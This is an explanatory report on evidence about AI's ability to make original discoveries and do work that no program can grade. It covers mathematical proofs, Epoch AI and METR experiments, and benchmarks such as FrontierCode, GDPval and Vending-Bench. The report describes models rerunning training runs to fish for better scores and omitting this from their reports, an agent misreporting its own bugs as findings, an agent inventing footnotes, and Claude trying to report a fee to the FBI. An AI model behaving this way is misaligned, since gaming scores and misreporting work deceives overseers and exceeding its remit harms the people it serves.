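The grid construction can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more differences of length one. To prove that suitable systems exist, it used tools that number theorists knew well but had not applied to this kind of geometry.

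OpenAI reports that the model found the proof autonomously. People chose the problem, which came from a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI was using to test the model. One person ran the model and two others verified the proof, according to Computational Complexity (2026). Outside mathematicians checked the proof again and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

Experts differed on how original the proof was. The number theorist Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new", as quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. These judgments are compatible, because the proof used existing tools to make a new connection between two fields. Mathematicians often make discoveries this way, so it would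 be odd to call the result recycling only because a model produced it.

### The Jacobian conjecture and faster algorithms

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move points according to polynomial formulas. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²). It changes shapes but preserves areas, and the polynomial map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²) undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial map scales areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, a polynomial map can undo it.

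On 19 July 2026, Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It works in three or more dimensions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

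Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) two AI-generated algorithms that OpenAI also published that month, one for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and one for multiplying whole numbers. Both take very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps for an input of length *n*. David Harvey, an expert on multiplication algorithms, noted that most researchers had believed *n* log *n* was the best possible for multiplication. In November OpenAI proved that, in a standard model of computation, the Fourier transform can be done in about *n*√(log *n*) operations and no fewer.

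### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x* and Li(*x*) is the estimate, the hypothesis implies that

|π(*x*) − Li(*x*)| < √*x* ln(*x*) / 8π

for every *x* above 2,657, where the π on the right is the usual constant. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the estimate must come within 1.1 million of that number.

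The proof by Alpöge and Claude derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a simpler version of the problem, which counts the solutions of an equation instead of primes. The method constructs a function that has a zero repeated *m* times at every solution, just as (*x* − 2)³ has a zero repeated three times at *x* = 2. If the function can have at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, there can be at most *D*/*m* solutions. The method was hard to transfer to whole numbers because they have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

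Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had seen two different ideas work together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real one. Claude then suggested imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain would have √*X* links. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

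An earlier attempt had involved much less mathematical guidance. An Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Claude did not prove it, but built on decades of human research to show that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previously proven figure of at least 41.6%.

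In March 2026, Tao had said that mathematicians prize problems like this one because a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. The proof seems to offer one or the other, but it is too early to know how much new understanding it contains. Alpöge's attempt to write it out for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The computer check establishes that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians still have to find out which ideas in the proof are useful elsewhere.

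### Asking models to invent a training method

Open-ended research has gone much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. The experiment compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of GPU time.

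On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method. But it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention its reruns in its report.

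The experiment tests execution as well as originality. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, yet they fell short of its results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. So when a model fails without the paper, the cause could be poor execution, a lack of ideas, or both.

The comparison is also harsh, because SDPO is a human success that researchers picked after the fact. Most human attempts to invent a training method fail too, and the experiment did not test human researchers with the same budget and a single try.

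### Rejected papers on two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives unexpected data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use and additional computing time for experiments. An author of each paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

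| Criterion | Personas | Data in tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Neither paper received its lowest score for originality. The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own, and they handled almost all the engineering without help. The agents failed mainly in judging which ideas deserved more work. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small or poorly designed experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It finished with more than 60% of its budget unspent.

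The agents also responded poorly to criticism. They could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents usually added caveats instead of changing the research. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, had nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. This could have lowered the scores, but it can't explain why the agents left so much of their budget unspent.

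### Why mathematics went better

Better models are only part of the explanation, because Fable 5 helped find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture but failed to find a better training method in Epoch AI's experiment. The help of a mathematician on the conjecture may account for some of this difference, but the differences between the tasks probably matter more.

The most common explanation is that mathematical answers are easy to check, but Epoch AI's task also had a numerical score. *How much has discovery accelerated?* compares public records of discovery up to August 2026 and finds a similar puzzle:

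| Kind of discovery | Change in 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software security flaws | Sharp acceleration | Reported flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August |
| Mathematical results | Probable acceleration | AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, one of them only in part |
| Better algorithms | No clear acceleration | The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate |

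A program can measure whether an algorithm is faster, so easy checking alone doesn't guarantee rapid progress. The cost and precision of each check may matter as well. A proof checker gives a definite result, while a training run uses expensive computing time and its result varies by chance. The records may also be misleading, because AI companies could be keeping better algorithms secret, and people have spent heavily on finding security flaws. The records end before OpenAI published its new algorithms in October.

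Another explanation is that AI systems succeed by trying many things. OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems, so the unit distance result might have been the one that happened to suit the model. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way, because people had for decades named solving it as a sign of very advanced AI. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of them by the end of the year. Large-scale search also doesn't rule out originality, since human mathematicians search too, and searching well requires recognising promising ideas.

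The choice of question matters, but so does how much the question leaves open. People chose the main question in the mathematical work and in both research tests. A famous conjecture already specifies what would count as an answer, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves which hypothesis to pursue, what evidence would support it and when the evidence was good enough, and they made these decisions badly. This explanation fits their study best, but it can't account for the failures in Epoch AI's experiment, where the target was clear.

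### Which claims survive

"AI cannot make original discoveries" combines several claims, and the evidence affects them differently.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot produce new results that experts value | False | The unit distance and Jacobian results |
| AI cannot connect ideas from distant fields | False | The use of number theory in the unit distance proof |
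| AI cannot invent new concepts | Undecided | The Riemann proof may contain some, but mathematicians are still working through it |
| AI cannot carry out open-ended research to a professional standard | Survives for models from mid-2026 | The experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues |

LeCun, Marcus and Bouchard's view implies that AI discoveries will remain limited to fields with formal checks and will need expert guidance. The unit distance proof counts against the need for guidance, but the limit to fields with formal checks has held up better. Security flaws lie outside mathematics, but they are also easy to confirm because an attack either works or doesn't. Williams likewise thinks the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not carry over to less abstract work.

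Nobody has repeated these experiments over several generations of models, so it is still unknown whether the last claim in the table describes a barrier or a shortfall. Researchers could find out by running a larger version of Kirgis and colleagues' study. They would collect unpublished questions from several sciences and give them to successive models and to qualified people who had not worked on those questions, with equal time and money. Reviewers would grade the resulting papers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one. If they would accept 25% of the human papers and 5% of the AI papers, the study would need nearly 50 papers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

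To find out why agents fail, the researchers could give some of them the original authors' main idea and others the idea with a full experimental plan. If an agent succeeds once it has the idea, it lacked originality. If it succeeds only with the plan, it lacked judgment about how to test the idea. If it fails even with the plan, it could not carry out the work.

Whether AI can choose worthwhile questions needs a separate test. AI agents and scientists could each propose research projects, and a funder could pick some from each group at random and pay the same human teams to carry them out. Several years later, experts who did not know where the projects came from would judge which had produced useful results. If the agents' projects did as well as the scientists', choosing the question would no longer be a part of discovery that only humans can do.

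## Whether AI can do work that no automatic test can grade

A computer can check a proof, but no program can reliably tell whether a research plan is promising, a chart is clear or a business decision was wise. When people grade such work, leading models do worse than you would expect from their scores on automatic tests. In November 2026, for example, none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any task. Newer models usually do better, but the tests are small and recent. It is still unclear whether AI's ability at this kind of work is catching up with its ability in programming and mathematics or falling further behind.

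### Why training favours work that a program can check

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt a model makes at a problem. If the problem is to fix a faulty program, software can score each attempt in seconds, so a developer can score millions of them. Automatic scoring fails where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

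People can supply the marks instead, but they are slow and inconsistent. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two ways of writing a report is better. If marks for equally good reports vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the true difference in quality is *d*, the developer needs about

*n* = 16 (σ / *d*)²

marks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 1 point and *d* is 0.2 points, that is 400 marks for each version. At 15 minutes per mark, one comparison takes 200 hours of reading.

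Developers have cheaper substitutes. They can train another model to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as the reward, although the model trained on that reward may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. They can also pay experts to write a rubric, a detailed list of criteria that a language model applies. A rubric makes part of a judgment checkable, so how much work counts as hard to verify depends partly on how much companies will spend.

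They have more reason to spend in some fields than in others. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by its researcher Anson Ho, notes that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers, with a median salary of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs, which pay roughly half as much. Ho therefore expects slower progress in writing than in programming.

### Code that works but fails review

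Programming allows a direct comparison, because the same code can be checked by both automatic tests and human reviewers. In August 2025 METR reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers found none of it ready to add to the project without changes. Common faults were missing tests, bad formatting and code that was hard to read.

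Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a test around this problem. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer listed the faults that would make them refuse the code. Code with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets.

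In one task, an agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was correct, but the maintainer rejected the code because changing where the function sends its messages later would split each long warning between two places.

Opus 4.8 had the highest scores in June 2026, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in its comparison. These figures come from different versions of the test, so they don't show how much models improved. The rules had already changed once, in version 1.1, which gives zero to any run that looked up a solution online, according to Epoch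 AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

In FrontierCode, automatic checks and a language model grade the models' code against criteria that maintainers wrote in advance. No maintainer reads the code, so a good solution that nobody foresaw could fail. To reduce this risk, the maintainers tried to write valid solutions that would fail their own rubrics and bad ones that would pass. A company could also turn a matter of taste, such as how clean code is, into a training reward by commissioning thousands of similar rubrics.

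Some conventions exist only inside a company. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test that uses private code licensed from businesses, where an agent has to learn each company's rules from the code. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, each run eight times. The margin of error would be about 11 points either way if all 80 runs were independent, and about 30 points if every run of a given task had the same result.

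### Research designs and professional documents

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks with no answer key. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models were "borderline above the bar". Yet Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. The grades seem to have captured whether a design was free of serious faults better than whether it was worth running.

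In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This also matters for training, because developers want to use models as graders where human grading is too expensive. A model that can't recognise a good argument would pass on its mistakes to the models trained on its grades.

Results on OpenAI's GDPval are much more favourable. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each task calls for a document or other piece of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that these graders rated the best model of 2025 as equal or better in just under half of the tasks. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.2 then reached parity with the experts only months after the test came out.

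Margondai and colleagues add that the graders often disagreed with each other. If each grader picks the better piece of work 80% of the time, two graders will agree on only 68% of comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²), and a model whose work is always worse will still win 20% of them. These grading errors pull results towards 50%, which makes a weak model look closer to parity than it is and makes a strong model's lead look smaller.

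GDPval also gives the model a complete brief and grades a single result. Ho thinks this is why parity on the test had so little visible effect on the economy. Tests need clean, self-contained tasks to run quickly and often, but much of a job is working out what the task is.

### Real tasks at Epoch AI and OpenAI

Ho took the opposite approach in February 2026 and gave agents three tasks from his own job, all of which they failed. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after two rounds of feedback totaling about 40 comments, it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. An OpenAI browser agent copied a finished article to a newsletter site but invented the footnotes.

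Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment planning. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

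The graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its staff, and a score of 100% meant the company could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean models were 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met mostly the easier criteria. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

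In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of their runs ended without an answer. Its code ran and its numbers were correct, but it wrongly reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

The November round added newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, a weakness in grading that METR's philosophy task also suggests.

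Anthropic's best score therefore rose by 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's did not change. Neither result is strong evidence about the trend, because there were only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models' scores on a single task has a standard deviation of 25 points, their average difference over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 17 points. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra would then be only just distinguishable from chance.

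The average also leaves out some successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the researchers keep dropping tasks that models can do well enough, no model will appear to meet the standard, however much of the company's work AI takes over. To avoid this, they would have to report the dropped tasks alongside the score.

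Another test ranks the two leading models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite poor results in software engineering. The tests don't necessarily contradict each other, since they cover different work. Personal impressions vary even more. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called the model "jagged AGI" after asking it to start a company and do original research.

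Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published its own comparison, in which its models did worse on tasks that employees gave them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection. People disagree about the reason. The gap also appears to be growing, according to Naam's analysis of OpenAI's figures.

### Shops, workdays and freelance projects

Profit is a simple measure of a business's success, but it depends on many decisions whose effects appear late. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, more than the one person who tried it. But every model also had runs that failed, including one in which Claude treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

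Andon Labs later released a harder version that lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000 on average, again starting from $500. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so the model missed most of what it could have earned. The two versions have different rules, so their totals are not comparable.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office. The first trial, in spring 2025, lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, weeks with a loss almost disappeared, though employees could still talk the agent into bad deals. By then Anthropic had switched to newer models, given the agent better tools and made it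 follow procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The improvement could have come from the newer models or from the tools and procedures.

Newer simulations add colleagues and company rules. In TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, the best early agents completed about 30% of 175 tasks, according to Margondai and colleagues. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a test in which responsibilities change during a nine-hour day. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The best model succeeded more than three times as often as most of the others, which would be hard to explain if language models could never do this kind of work.

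The results for freelance work are much worse. The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, contains 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in 23 fields including architecture and animation. People judge whether a client would accept the agent's work. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in late 2025, and the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026, according to HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

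A pass-or-fail score can hide a lot of improvement, even when there seems to be almost no progress. Suppose the work must meet all 20 of a client's requirements, and a model's failures are independent of each other.

| Share of requirements the model meets | Share of projects the client accepts |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An improvement as large as the one from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 would hardly change the acceptance rate, while a smaller one later on would raise it sharply. Real requirements vary in difficulty, and the last few may be the ones that need judgment, which would keep the acceptance rate low for longer than the table implies. An acceptance rate that stays near zero is therefore weak evidence for a barrier, and researchers would learn more by also publishing the share of requirements met.

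Poor vision could explain some of the failures too. METR (2026) found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models misread the screen. An agent that can't see that a building plan is crooked will fail an architecture project even if it has good taste.

### Poor judgment, a delay or missing context

These results have three possible explanations. Models may lack a kind of judgment that current training cannot provide. They may be acquiring it later than they acquired coding skill, because the training signal is weaker. Or they may have enough judgment but lack the background that a human colleague would have.

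Missing context clearly matters in some cases. Ho thought that Claude's article suffered partly because the model had too little information about his preferences as a writer, and an agent cannot follow a company's unwritten rules until it has learned them. Patel's argument about learning on the job predicts the same failures. A human expert new to the company would also make some of these mistakes.

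But a lack of context can't explain the most telling failures. The models Epoch AI tested received about as much background as a new employee. One of the graphic design tasks came with many examples of the company's style, and Fable 5.1 still produced a crowded chart where a designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra could have found that its own settings had caused the empty answers without any knowledge of Epoch AI. For the freelance projects, reviewers had checked that the instructions and materials were complete, as Epoch AI explains in its review of such tests. According to a comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the failed projects were below professional quality, and 35.7% were incomplete or badly formed.

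The case for a lasting gap in judgment is strongest where models assess work, including their own. If models are good judges, developers who lack enough human grades could use a model to grade millions of attempts at a task that no program can check. But if models prefer their own drafts to better ones, this training would reinforce the faults it was meant to remove. That is a reason to expect slow progress, but not a barrier in principle, because a model could also learn how to judge from human grades.

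A delay best explains the changes over time. METR's grades for test design rose within a year, Fable 5.2 did far better than Fable 5.1 at Epoch AI, and a chart-making task went from being a test item to being routinely automated. Ho gave an even chance that an AI would write his articles to his satisfaction by late 2028 or early 2029, about a year later than his forecast for AI rebuilding a complex interactive website, a programming task. OpenAI's internal results suggest that the gap is growing, at least for now, and a delay that keeps getting longer would be hard to distinguish from a barrier.

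### Trends that would separate the explanations

Epoch AI cautioned that the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. One reason is that the scores have no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small increase in a test score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, so a rise from 65% to 82% can't be compared with a rise on a coding test.

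Repair time would be a better measure. Experts would record how many minutes they need to bring each piece of work up to the standard they expect from an employee, and how many minutes the whole job would have taken them. A repair time of zero would mean that the work was good enough to use. If a report would take an expert ten hours to write and takes two hours to repair, the model has saved at most eight. Minutes mean the same thing in every field, so researchers could compare programming with writing or design.

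The researchers would need pairs of tasks that take people equally long, with only one task in each pair that a program can check. They would keep the tasks secret and give all of them to every new generation of models and to newly hired people. Graders should not know who did the work. They should also regrade some old work in each round, because their standards may rise as they get used to better models. In a separate condition, agents would receive months of past files and could question an experienced colleague.

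| Measurement | Lasting gap in judgment | Delay | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair time for hard-to-check work over successive models | Levels off well above zero | Follows the curve for checkable work, some months or years later | Falls mainly when agents receive more background |
| New employees with the same materials as the agents | Do much better than the agents | Do better at first, then lose their lead | Have similar trouble |
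| Agents with past files and a colleague to ask | Improve little | Improve little | Improve a lot |

Researchers would need about 200 tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of acceptable work from 10% to 20%, while Epoch AI used 11. At two hours of expert time per task, grading six models would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Several companies could share the work by contributing tasks from their own offices, which would also show whether Epoch AI's results hold for tasks other than research.
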